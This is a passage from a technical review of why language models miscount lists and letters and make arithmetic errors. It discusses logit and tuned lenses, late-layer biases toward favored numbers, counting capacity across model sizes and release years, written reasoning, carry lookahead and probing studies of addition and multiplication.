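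A simple calculation shows how much this crowding could reduce accuracy. Suppose the averages for neighboring low counts are 6 units apart along a line, and individual prompts scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1. A readout that picks the nearest average will be right 99.7% of the time. If the scatter stays the same and the averages are three times closer, accuracy falls to 68%, and at six times closer it falls to 38%. Real vectors have many dimensions and their scatter may change, so the actual losses could be smaller or larger.

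Late MLP blocks have more influence on high counts because those counts are crowded together, even if the blocks behave the same way at every count. If the network can barely separate 27 from 28, a small bias toward one of them determines the answer, while the same bias wouldn't change the answer for 3 or 4. This would explain why suppressing the blocks helps high counts and hardly affects low ones.

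The 20% gain is a maximum, so the typical gain may be lower. It also comes from different models and counts than those Ait Hou and colleagues studied. Their experience with eight near misses is a reason to check the result on lists that were not used to choose the blocks.

### What the logit lens can miss

Much of the evidence that late layers override a correct answer comes from seeing the right number ranked first in a middle layer but not at the end. *interpreting GPT* applied the logit lens to GPT-2, where intermediate predictions approach the final answer fairly smoothly. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in BLOOM and the small OPT model, the top prediction in more than half of the layers is often the token the model has just read.

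One cause is what the lens leaves out. At any layer,

final vector = current vector + everything the later layers will add

and the logit lens treats the second term as zero. But later layers may add something to every prompt that earlier layers have learned to rely on. Suppose they always raise "8" by three points relative to "10". Earlier layers can allow for this by giving "10" a head start of two points even when the answer is 8. The lens will then show "10" in the middle of the network and "8" at the end. On a list of ten this looks like suppression of the correct count, but the same thing happens on a list of eight.

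The tuned-lens paper measured how far the lens's average predictions differed from the model's average output over a large sample of text. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits, which roughly means the lens gave a typical output token 16 to 32 times too little probability. By the same measure, the final outputs of two models of very different size, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

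A second cause is that directions change meaning between layers. A few dimensions with very large values can also dominate a vector in some layers but not others, so the lens may misread a correct count in a middle layer.

The tuned lens corrects for both problems by adjusting the vector *h* before applying the unembedding:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A · h + b)

The vector *b* represents what the later layers add on average, and the matrix *A* maps the directions of one layer to those of the last. Each layer has its own *A* and *b*. The researchers train both to reproduce the model's final output, without using the correct answers, so the tuned lens cannot learn to count from labels as a probe might. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, it was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at intermediate layers.

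Because of this training target, the tuned lens can hide a correct count that later layers override. If an early feature reliably predicts that the model will answer 8, the lens may display "8" before the network has computed that answer. Since the lens is biased toward the final answer, it would be more convincing if it showed the right number leading midway on lists of many lengths and losing near the end. Neither a constant added by the later layers nor training the probe on true counts could explain that result.

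Venkatesh and Ait Hou and colleagues used the plain logit lens, as did Datta and colleagues in their letter-counting study. Some of the results suggest caution about relying on it. On the tally question, the lens showed "8" after layer 26 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, but the model answered 10. In the list experiments, the lens showed a similar late switch to the wrong digit in both Qwen and Gemma, but reversing a late MLP block rarely helped Gemma.

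### An override or a default

A late push towards a favorite number could overturn a strong signal for the correct count, or it could be the output prior acting as a default when that signal is weak. In this invented example, a model counts a list of ten as eight either way:

| | Lead of "10" over "8" before the late layers | Change made by the late layers | Final lead of "10" |
|---|---|---|---|
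| Override of a strong signal | +6 | −8 | −2 |
| Default with a weak signal | +0.5 | −2.5 | −2 |

The effect of removing the late push over many prompts would depend on how far "10" leads "8" before the late layers. If that lead varies with a standard deviation of 1, an average lead of 6 is practically always enough to make the model reliable. An average lead of 0.5 puts "10" ahead of "8" only about 69% of the time, and competition from "9" and "11" reduces accuracy further.

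Another test is to look at lists where the correct count is also the model's default answer. A component that promotes the default should help on these lists, while one that opposes the correct count should hurt. Llama-3.2-1B counted eight apples correctly until Venkatesh zeroed the block, and Qwen 2.5 32B loses accuracy on even counts when the researchers weaken a late block. Both results suggest that these blocks promote a default.

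Dai and Fan report that Claude Fable 5, a frontier model from Anthropic, counts identical items exactly up to 317 apart from isolated slips, then fails within a narrow range of lengths. When lists exceed the tested models' limits, wrong answers are often round numbers, whatever the true count. A component that suppressed correct counts in general should also have caused errors on shorter lists, so this pattern fits better with a default to round numbers that matters only once the count has become vague. Other errors in the study are too low by exactly 100, so such a default does not explain every failure.

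Llama-3.2-3B remains the best candidate for a model whose late layers override a correct answer. For ten apples, the correct number ranked highest before layer 26, and replacing the block's output there with its average brought answers on other lists close to the correct count. But those answers were exact only half the time, and the highest-ranked number before the block was wrong for nine, eleven and twelve apples. These results fit a rough count combined with a strong bias towards 14 better than a precise count that one block erases.

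The repairs are also smaller than one would expect if a single late block were suppressing a strong, readable signal. Probes recover the true count from 85% of the common-word lists that Qwen 2.5 32B gets wrong, but reversing a late block fixes only 20% of the selected failures. Several blocks may together push the model toward the wrong answer, and the probe may also read a signal that the output layer can't use. Sunnam and colleagues improved single-digit counting by correcting the output matrix, without removing any late block.

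An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the strength of the count. The researcher would keep the true count fixed, vary the separators and how distinctive the items are, and use a tuned lens to measure the correct number's lead before the late layers. If the late layers supply a default, their push towards the favored number should stay about the same, and the answer should become correct once the lead exceeds that push. If they override correct counts, the push should grow with the lead, so the model should still fail on lists where the count is clear. Removing the responsible blocks together should then restore the exact number on nearly all of those lists.

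## Whether larger models, further training or written reasoning remove the errors

The claim that scale doesn't fix counting can mean that larger models count no better than smaller ones, that they improve only slowly, or that they fail in the same way on longer inputs. The last two can both be true, and a test with a fixed range of lengths can make a small improvement look large. For example, if a test uses lists of 3 to 15 items, a model that counts perfectly up to 10 items and always fails beyond that gets 8 of the 13 lengths right, or 62%. A model whose limit is 14 items gets 12 right, or 92%. Its accuracy is about 30 points higher, although it counts only four items further.

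### Finding the point of failure

Dai and Fan avoid this problem by measuring counting capacity, lengthening the list until the model's limit is clear. In their standard test, the list is a string of a's separated by commas, and the model has to answer with a single integer.

The first wrong answer is a poor measure of the limit because it is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model gave an exact answer at some greater length. Dai and Fan instead look for the cut that best divides the record into a mostly right part and a mostly wrong part. For a cut after the first *k* of *n* lengths, they calculate

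ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the numbers of exact answers before and after the cut, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the corresponding rates. The counting capacity is the cut with the highest value, provided that *p*₁ is above one half and *p*₂ below it. Two rates always fit a record at least as well as one, so the researchers accept a cut only if it improves the fit by more than ln *n*.

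Suppose a model is right on 38 of the first 40 lengths and on 2 of the next 20. Fitting separate accuracy rates on either side of a cut at 40 gives a log-likelihood ℓ of about −14.4. Fitting a single rate of 40 in 60 gives −38.2. The improvement of 23.8 is well above the threshold of ln 60 ≈ 4.1, so the capacity is 40.

Repeated scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so smaller differences between models mean little. Capacity depends more on the model than on the symbol and separator. Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator, and found that differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of capacity, while the combinations accounted for 6%.

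### Size and release date

Dai and Fan tested 205 models, many of them with reasoning both on and off. The median capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning, although the scans could have continued to 3,000. The researchers also grouped the measurements by release year and compared capacity with the context window, the longest text a model accepts:

| Release year | Models | Median capacity | Median context window (tokens) |
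|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 35 | 12,288 |
| 2024 | 22 | 27 | 128,000 |
| 2025 | 82 | 44 | 230,400 |
| 2026 | 77 | 56 | 1,000,000 |

Between 2023 and 2026, the median counting capacity rose 1.6-fold while the median context window grew about 80-fold. The 2023 medians come from only four models, but counting also improved slowly when measured from 2024: capacity doubled while the context window grew about eightfold. The two need not grow in proportion, but the comparison shows that a model can accept a very long text without being able to count what is in it.

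Larger models count further on average, but the gain for a given increase in size is modest. Across the 103 models with a public size, the rank correlation between capacity and the total number of parameters was 0.69. In the Qwen3.5 family with reasoning off, capacity was 35 at 9 billion parameters, 40 at 27 billion, 51 at 122 billion and 72 at 397 billion. The largest of these models has about 42 times as many parameters as the smallest and about twice the capacity. At that rate, ten times as many parameters would multiply capacity by about 1.6.

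Size and recency don't reliably predict an individual model's capacity. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, had a capacity of 54 without reasoning, compared with 76 for Kimi K2.6, which has about 1 trillion. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 618 without reasoning, but its successor Opus 4.7 reached only 158 and Opus 5 only 179. Some of Opus 4.6's lead may come from written counting, because 35% of its replies departed from the requested single-number format. But only 5% of Opus 4.1's replies did so, and it still reached 580.

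Training data can matter more than size. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* tested whether models correctly predict where lines break in text wrapped to a fixed width. GPT-2-XL succeeded in 19.7% of cases, while the smaller Pythia-410m succeeded in 63.8%. Size did help within the Pythia family, where success rose from 36.1% at 160 million parameters to 63.8% at 410 million. The paper attributes the gap between families to their training data and how much formatted text it contained.

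### Model size on short lists

Ait Hou and colleagues found that larger Qwen 2.5 models counted short lists more accurately. On lists of 3 to 15 common words, the models counted correctly in 57.5% of cases at 14 billion parameters, 70.4% at 32 billion and 88.7% at 72 billion. The researchers ran the largest model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which is more likely to hurt accuracy than to help it.

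Such a large gain shows that scale helps, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the largest model can count much further. The scores are close to those of the imaginary models that fail after 10 and 14 items. Real Qwen models don't have such a clean cutoff, since the 32-billion-parameter version does far worse on 11 items than on 10.

Scores can also differ more between models of similar size than they rise from the smallest to the largest Qwen model. At 32 billion parameters, OLMo 2 scored 30.2%, about 40 points below Qwen. Llama 3.1 70B scored 46.5%, about 42 points below the largest Qwen model.

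Datta and colleagues found that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters counted letters no better than models with 2 to 3 billion, but this doesn't establish that scale has no effect. When every model is close to chance, accuracy can hide real improvement. If "1" leads the correct "2" by 3 logits in the smaller model and by 0.5 in the larger one, both answer "1" and are marked wrong. And if letter counting improved as slowly as Qwen3.5's capacity for repeated items, a fourfold increase in size would extend the range models can count by only about 30%.

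### Changes during post-training

Ait Hou and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the stage that includes instruction tuning. Before post-training, Qwen 2.5 32B was already 47 percentage points more accurate on common-word lists of even length than on those of odd length. The gap grew to 77 points afterwards. In the 14-billion-parameter model, it grew from 22 to 53 points.

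The accuracy gap between even and odd lengths can widen because a model improves on even lengths or because it gets worse on odd ones. But the wrong answers also became more concentrated after post-training. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share that were 8, 12 or 14 rose from 45% to 72%. Post-training evidently strengthened the model's existing preference for these numbers.

OLMo 2's bias toward one middle-sized number developed later, during post-training. Before that, its wrong answers were mostly small numbers such as 4, 5 and 6, and only 7% were the middle-sized number. The share rose to 17% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and to 28% in the final model.

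The researchers looked for a cause in OLMo's training data but didn't find one. In a sample of 50,000 documents, a number's frequency correlated with the model's counting accuracy overall, but not for counts of eight or more. The favored number also wasn't unusually common in the preferred answers in the preference data.

General post-training therefore does not remove the errors and may make them more systematic. Training aimed at counting can work much better. Garcia brought Qwen3-8B to 91.7% accuracy on counts from 1 to 9 by adapting its attention heads for 200 steps. Such training has to cover the kind of count and the prompt format being tested, and Garcia's result doesn't show that the model would count longer lists correctly.

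### Reasoning about identical items

Many recent models can write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Dai and Fan compared 77 of these models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

The zero conceals large changes in both directions:

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
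|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 80* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 36 | 121* |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83 | at least 40* |

\* Measured with a limit of 32,768 output tokens instead of 8,192.

Dai and Fan suggest that written counting is a separate mechanism with its own limit. It helps models that could hardly count without writing, but it can hurt models whose immediate answers were already better than their written counts. Gemma 4 26B, for example, keeps recounting until it runs out of tokens. Sixteen models reached the original token limit before they began to miscount. Increasing that limit fourfold raised the median gain across all pairs only from zero to one item.

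Written notes help a model less when it counts identical items, because they can't mark a place in the list. After noting that the third item in "apple, pear, fig, plum" is fig, the model can find fig and continue from there. A note that the third item in "a, a, a, a" is an a doesn't help it find its place, because every item matches. To continue from the right place, the model has to know how many items it has already passed, which is the count it is trying to write down.

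Numbering a copy of the list does not fully solve the problem. The model can write "1 a, 2 a, 3 a" without a mistake in the numbers, but it must still stop when the copy is as long as the original. Dai and Fan found that the model had counted its own output instead of the list in 247 of the 697 wrong traces they classified. Many of these copies ran past the end of the list or stopped at a round number. In another 95 traces, the model divided the list into groups and got the size of the last one wrong.

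The traces also only partly show how a model reached its answer. In 434 of the 697 traces, the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning. Some correct answers also had no visible calculation behind them. One model stopped its written tally at 93 and then gave the correct answer, 198.

Dai and Fan checked whether long tasks in general were the problem by using tasks in which every step has a name. In one, the model follows a shuffled chain of links from word to word. Claude Sonnet 5 followed chains of up to 299 links, although it could count only 89 identical items. It also kept a running total through 320 numbered changes without an error.

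This supports the explanation about marking places, but it does not explain why Claude Sonnet 5 fails at 89 items in particular. When Dai and Fan asked the same model to copy lists of identical items, it made exact copies of up to 448 items, so it must have some way of tracking its position. If it could number the items while copying them, it should be able to count well beyond 89. Either numbering the items disrupts the copying, or the model does not use this method when it reasons.

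The copying limit also affects counting with tools. A short program can count any list exactly if it receives the original text. If the model has to type the list into the program, the program counts the model's copy, including any mistakes. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied lists exactly only up to 420 items, and then left out whole blocks. Giving the program direct access to the stored text would avoid these copying errors. Dai and Fan switched tools off when they measured capacity, so their limits apply only to models without tools.

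Switching reasoning off also does not always stop a model from working in text. In one of Dai and Fan's additional tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its counting in 400 of 460 replies with reasoning off. Such cases reduce the measured difference between having reasoning on and off. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), a study of counting objects in images, found that prompts asking only for the answer also did not prevent reasoning: Gemini 3.7 Flash still used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer. Switching reasoning off in GPT-5 mini lowered its accuracy by 9.4 percentage points and reduced the number of objects it could reliably count from 7 to 2.

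### Writing out distinct items

Written steps work much better when the items differ. Ait Hou and colleagues told three models to list the items before giving the total. Each model received 120 lists of 10 to 15 items. Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B reached about 98% to 100% accuracy on both even and odd lengths, and OLMo 2 32B reached 100% on even lengths and 97% on odd ones. The bias toward even numbers disappeared in Qwen and Gemma.

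Training a model to reason did not have the same effect. R1-Distill Qwen 32B still favored even numbers and counted only 40.2% of common-word lists correctly. The model received no instruction to list the items, so it may have the ability but not use it. Listing every item seems to matter more than writing some reasoning.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder version in which the items are scattered through a long text. The models had to count between 1 and 20 short records in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. In the shortest passages, median accuracy without reasoning was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Across all lengths, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points in the 12 models or pairs of models compared.

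The gains shrank when the text was long. With five records in a passage of 1,000 tokens, reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B from 36.7% to 100%. In a passage of 20,000 tokens, it raised accuracy only from 33.3% to 43.3%. Shan and colleagues explain this with a simple approximation. If the model misses each record with probability γ, it finds all *N* records with probability

(1 − γ)^N

A model with a 2% chance of missing each record finds all 20 records about 67% of the time. If longer text raises that chance to 5%, the model finds all 20 only about 36% of the time. Writing out the steps therefore changes where errors occur but does not eliminate them.

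*Contextual Counting* (2024) reports the same pattern in an older model, GPT-4o, which had to give counts for four regions of a sequence. On 30 sequences per length, its accuracy with a written running count was 94% at length 128, 59% at 256 and 21% at 512, compared with 19%, 11% and 2% when it answered directly.

Dividing the input is another way to keep each count small. Shan and colleagues cite a second 2026 paper by Hasani and others, which examines how models combine partial counts when the input is already divided into parts. If a list of 200 identical items came in ten marked groups of 20, most models would only have to make counts within their capacity and then add them. They could also refer to the markers in their written notes, which they couldn't do when they tried to form their own groups. But if a model counts each group correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent,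 it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

### Spelling out a word

Written reasoning can also help models count the letters in a word. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Xu and Ma as evidence that explicit reasoning reliably makes models count letters correctly, while scale and fine-tuning do not. "Reliably" is too strong for long strings whose letters are merged into tokens, because writing out the count made GPT-4o mini less accurate on them. Both cited works predate the models of 2026, so they don't measure how often current models miscount letters.

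Writing a word out letter by letter helps the model count a given letter. The written letters have an order and a definite end, and the model can compare each one with the letter it has to count. Long runs of identical items don't help in either way.

### Why written steps help

Written steps could help under any of the main explanations. They give the network more passes to compute, which would help if it lacked capacity. They bring information from distant items close to the answer, which would help if the network failed to route that information. They also put the total into the text as a number, which the model can copy even if it could not read its internal count or if a late preference for another answer had outweighed that count.

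Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tested whether reasoning forms a new count or makes better use of an existing one. They showed seven models one letter per turn and then asked which of two letters had appeared more often. The standard condition used 40 letters with a difference of about 4, such as 22 A's and 18 B's. When the models answered directly, the probability they gave to the correct letter was generally no better than chance.

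To see which letters influenced the answer, Xue and colleagues fitted the equation

score for A − score for B = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

where *x* is 1 for an A and −1 for a B. A model that counts correctly gives every position the same weight *w*. In direct answers, the last letters had much more weight than those in the middle. With reasoning, the weights became nearly equal.

Late suppression of a correct count does not easily explain the uneven weights. A fixed preference for A would change *b*, and a component that weakened the whole count would reduce all the weights equally. Neither would give the last letters more weight than the others. The direct answers seem to depend on an incomplete tally, either because the model never formed a full one or because information from earlier letters did not reach the answer.

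Xue and colleagues favor the view that written reasoning builds a count that the model lacked. In the traces they examined, the models went through the letters again, and the final answer drew on the totals they had written. But they chose these traces as illustrations, and they acknowledge that the attention patterns alone do not rule out that the model already had a count. Practice did not make the written steps unnecessary, since direct answers became less accurate but more confident over ten games with feedback on each answer.

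Shan and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B answers without written reasoning, certain attention heads collect information from many records at once. Ablating 32 of these heads changed the model's count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers, which is causal evidence that direct answers depend on them. When the model reasons in writing, attention heads mostly focus on one record at a time, just before the model writes it down.

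The internal count was also much clearer with reasoning. A simple classifier identified an item's place in the count from the model's vectors in 98% of cases, compared with 46% without reasoning. This comparison is biased toward reasoning, because the researchers chose traces with numbered items, and a vector just after a written "7" will naturally contain that number. But they found key parts of the same mechanism when the models listed items without numbers, so written numerals can't be the whole explanation.

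For long or scattered inputs, the evidence fits a routing failure better than late suppression. Each written step has to retrieve only one item, which works best when the previous item helps to identify the next. Late suppression does not explain why written reasoning helps reliably with distinct items but not with identical ones. A shortage of capacity may still contribute, because reasoning raised DeepSeek V3.2's limit on identical items from 12 to at least 80. Extra passes can therefore help even when the items don't help the model find its place.

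Models may miscount short lists for a different reason. Probes recover the true length of most of the lists of up to 15 items that models miscount. When a model numbers the items, the right answer is the last number it has written. Copying that number could bypass a misaligned readout or outweigh a preference for even numbers, and accuracy would be close to 100% in either case.

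## Whether the explanations carry over to arithmetic and other symbolic tasks

Datta and colleagues ask why language models fail at simple symbolic tasks, but all their experiments involve counting letters. Arithmetic is a good test of whether their answer holds more widely. The prompt states the numbers, so the model does not need to know spelling. A calculation also produces intermediate values, such as carries, that researchers can look for inside the network.

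### Arithmetic by many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how pretrained models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their main model, Llama-3-8B, represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it produces the whole answer in one forward pass. They used activation patching to find the components that affect the answer, with 100 correctly answered prompts for each of the four basic operations.

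A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the answer position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network compute the result. The model kept 96% of its performance when the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average values. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the answer position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

An MLP block consists of thousands of neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it responds. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these to a simple rule, which they call a heuristic. One neuron, for instance, raises the scores of numbers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. No rule finds the answer alone, but several together can. With invented scores for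 226 − 68 = 158:

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result lies between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result is even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If the neurons for the last rule fail to respond, 158 and 160 tie, and a small contribution from elsewhere in the model determines the answer. Ablation confirmed that the rules matter. Accuracy was about 95% before ablation, and zeroing the neurons for one rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where that rule applied and by less on other prompts.

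To explain the errors, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons added less to the correct answer's logit. They conclude that the model promotes the correct answer too weakly. However, the difference was small, and they did not measure how much the same neurons raised the wrong answer's logit, so competition between answers may also contribute to the errors.

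In counting, researchers suspect that late MLP blocks override a finished count. In arithmetic, these blocks compute the result, and a probe applied before them does not recover an accurate answer that they could suppress. If the wrong number still ranks highest after a late block, the block may simply have failed to complete the calculation.

### A carry from two digits away

People usually add from right to left, but language models write the answer from left to right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied what this does to carries. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit per token, so they have to choose the hundreds digit first. For 147 + 255, the calculation is:

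- Units: 7 + 5 = 12, which gives 2 and a carry of 1.
- Tens: 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, which gives 0 and a carry of 1.
- Hundreds: 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 402.

To begin the answer to 147 + 255 with "4", a model must already have computed that the units produce a carry and that this carry passes through the tens. Baeumel and colleagues propose that models look only one digit ahead. This is enough for 147 + 293, because 4 + 9 = 13 produces a carry whatever the units are. But in 147 + 255 the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and a model that ignores them can't determine whether the answer begins with 3 or 4.

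The researchers tested this with 100 problems for each pattern of carries. The last two columns show how often the first digit was right:

| Example | Pattern | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | No carry | 100% | 100% |
| 236 + 125 | The units carry, but the tens do not | 100% | 99% |
| 252 + 163 | The tens carry by themselves | 100% | 99% |
| 246 + 155 | The tens add up to 9 and the units carry | 77% | 81% |
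| 256 + 142 | The tens add up to 9 and the units do not carry | 71% | 86% |

The errors occur where the proposal predicts, but the models do better there than the 50% that guessing would give, so they must get some information from the units. Baeumel and colleagues also claim a close match on ordinary problems. Their rule predicts 97.4% accuracy on the first digit, and the models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. This prediction treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. But 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, so guessing in those cases would give about 95% accuracy overall. Three of the four measured scores are higher.

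Linear probes support the idea that the models do not work out the later digits in time. When Mistral and Gemma wrote the first digit, probes at every layer identified the units digit of the result in fewer than 24% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. However, all the model needs from the units is whether they add up to 10 or more, so a probe for this would be a more direct test. The probes were also worse at reading the hundreds digit on problems where the tens add up to 9. In list counting, by contrast, probes usually recovered the true count when the model gave a wrong one.

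A lack of capacity doesn't explain these errors well. Llama-3-8B, which is about the same size, made none on the same problems, because it writes a three-digit result as one token and has to determine all three digits at once. With six-digit numbers, it needed two tokens for the result and made a similar error. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds into the thousands, and the model often got the thousands digit wrong. Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether much larger models look further ahead.

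Adding more numbers makes the carry harder to predict. With four numbers, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3, and 9 of the 37 possible sums of the tens digits leave it uncertain. The models' accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts, but it was lower than predicted with eight or more numbers.

### Correct digits behind wrong sums

Probes can nevertheless find the correct digit in some additions that the model gets wrong. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on 800 additions of three-digit numbers, chosen so that the model got half of them wrong. They trained one set of probes on the model's activations at the equals sign to predict the first digit it would write, and another set to predict the correct first digit. In the last layers, the best probes were about 92% accurate for the model's digit and more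 than 90% accurate for the correct one. Since the model got half the additions wrong, a probe that is 90% accurate overall must find the correct digit in at least 80% of those.

The type of probe made a large difference. A linear regression, which reads the digit off a straight line, did poorly at every layer. A circular probe, which projects the vector onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, worked well for both digits. It gives each digit 36 degrees, so 9 lies next to 0. A classifier with a separate row for each digit, the same form as the model's own output layer, also worked. A researcher who tried only the regression might have concluded that the correct digit was missing.

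A probe could also succeed by adding the numbers itself. Sun and colleagues checked for this by training probes to read the two original numbers. By layer 5, these probes could read each digit with 88% to 100% accuracy, but no probe could reliably read the sum until much later layers, so the probes do not seem to do the whole addition. Sun and colleagues think it more likely that the probe refines partial, noisy information than that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer.

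This appears to conflict with the carry study, in which probes were less accurate on the problems that models got wrong. The choice of training problems may explain the difference. Baeumel and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary additions, which the models mostly get right, so a probe could score well by predicting the model's answer. Sun and colleagues trained on a set in which half the answers were wrong, so their probes had to distinguish the correct digit from the one the model gave.

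But training on so many errors also lets a probe learn what the errors have in common. Suppose a model often misses a carry when the tens add up to 9. A probe that can read the model's output digit and the sum of the tens could then add the missing 1, even if the model never computed the correct digit. Testing the probe on kinds of errors it was not trained on would help rule this out.

Sun and colleagues trained similar probes only on plain additions, then applied them to written solutions to GSM8K word problems. The probes classified steps in these solutions as correct or incorrect with about 85% accuracy. Garcia looked for the final answer to such problems before the model started writing and found almost no trace of it, whereas Sun and colleagues read the vector just before the result of a single addition.

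When the detector flagged a step, Sun and colleagues told the model that the step looked suspicious and had it recalculate the result. The best wording corrected only 11.8% of the 178 real errors, though it left all 22 wrongly flagged steps unchanged. Recalculating uses the same network, so it does not test whether a late component suppressed the correct digit. Testing that would require intervening on late layers, which they did not attempt. Misaligned digit rows are not a general problem for addition, since Garcia found that Qwen3-8B's original rows chose the right single-digit sum 93.3% of the time.

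### Multiplication without a running sum

There is good evidence that a network can fail at multiplication because it never forms a needed intermediate value. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. The networks wrote the result starting with the units digit, so they did not have to anticipate carries, unlike those in the addition study.

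If *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units, the running sum at position *k* is

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢ · bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from position k − 1

The last digit of ĉₖ goes into the result, and the rest becomes the next carry. For 12 × 34:

- Position 0: 2 × 4 = 8. Write 8.
- Position 1: 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
- Position 2: 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. Write 4, which gives 408.

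In a four-digit multiplication, a middle digit depends on many such products, and the network has to bring them together from different positions.

A network with two layers and four attention heads per layer got less than 1% of the results entirely right after standard training. It learned the first three digits and the last one but not the four in between. A network of the same design reached 100% when its training included the written steps at first and then gradually removed them. Its first layer stored products of digit pairs at earlier positions, and its second layer retrieved the relevant ones. A linear probe could read the running sum much more accurately from this network than from the one that failed.

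Bai and colleagues then tested the explanation by also training the second layer's attention heads to encode the running sum. The two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without any written steps. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because training the network to encode the missing quantity fixed the problem.

Two layers are therefore enough for the task, and adding layers alone did not help, since a 12-layer network also stayed below 1% after standard training. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that scaling does not help, but they also cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after fine-tuning. A much larger model, or the training that came with it, may overcome most of the difficulty. Their own networks were also trained only on multiplication, so a general language model might fail for a different reason.

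*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to writing the digits in a line. When the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step depends only on neighboring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply, which is further evidence that the task does not require a large network. But language models read text as a line of tokens, so they still have to learn to connect distant digits.

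### Checking a sum too early

Models can also fail to notice a wrong result they could have calculated correctly. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Validation Gap*, using four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short word problem and a solution, which the model had to judge as valid or invalid. The sums were simple, such as 5 + 8 = 13. Some solutions had a wrong number in the equation, and others had one in the final sentence, such as "Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

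The weakest model correctly judged both the faulty and the correct version of a solution in about 60% of pairs, and the strongest in about 99%. But the models could do this without adding the numbers. If the equation gives 13 and the final sentence gives 16, comparing the two is enough. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the models rely heavily on attention heads in lower and middle layers that make this comparison, and called them consistency heads. If a solution gives 16 in both places, these heads find no mismatch, so the model has to compare 16 with its own result.

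The model computes the sum mostly in higher layers, too late for the consistency heads to use it when checking for errors. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added activations from higher layers to the residual stream in lower layers, error detection improved greatly. This supports the explanation that the model fails to route information across layers, but it does not prove that only the sum was missing, because the added activations may contain other information.

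The location of the check may also explain why an outside probe can detect errors better than the model can. Sun and colleagues found their most useful signal in layer 25 of 26, well after the middle layers where Bertolazzi and colleagues found the check in other models.

### Explaining a rule without following it

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) argues more broadly that language models can explain procedures they cannot reliably carry out. When Zhang asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both answered that 9.11 is larger, and Claude calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. Yet both models correctly described how to compare decimals digit by digit.

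Zhang blames these failures on how the models are designed and trained. A number's vector mixes the contexts in which the number appears, so 9.11 may also be represented as a software version, which comes after 9.9. MLP blocks can only approximate exact operations, and next-word training does not connect describing a procedure with carrying it out. Zhang concludes that larger models will have the same problem.

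The claim about MLP blocks is too strong for short inputs. An approximation still gives an exact answer if its error is too small to change which digit the network ranks first. Bai and colleagues' two-layer network multiplied all 1,000 held-out pairs of four-digit numbers correctly. The claim is more plausible for numbers of unlimited length.

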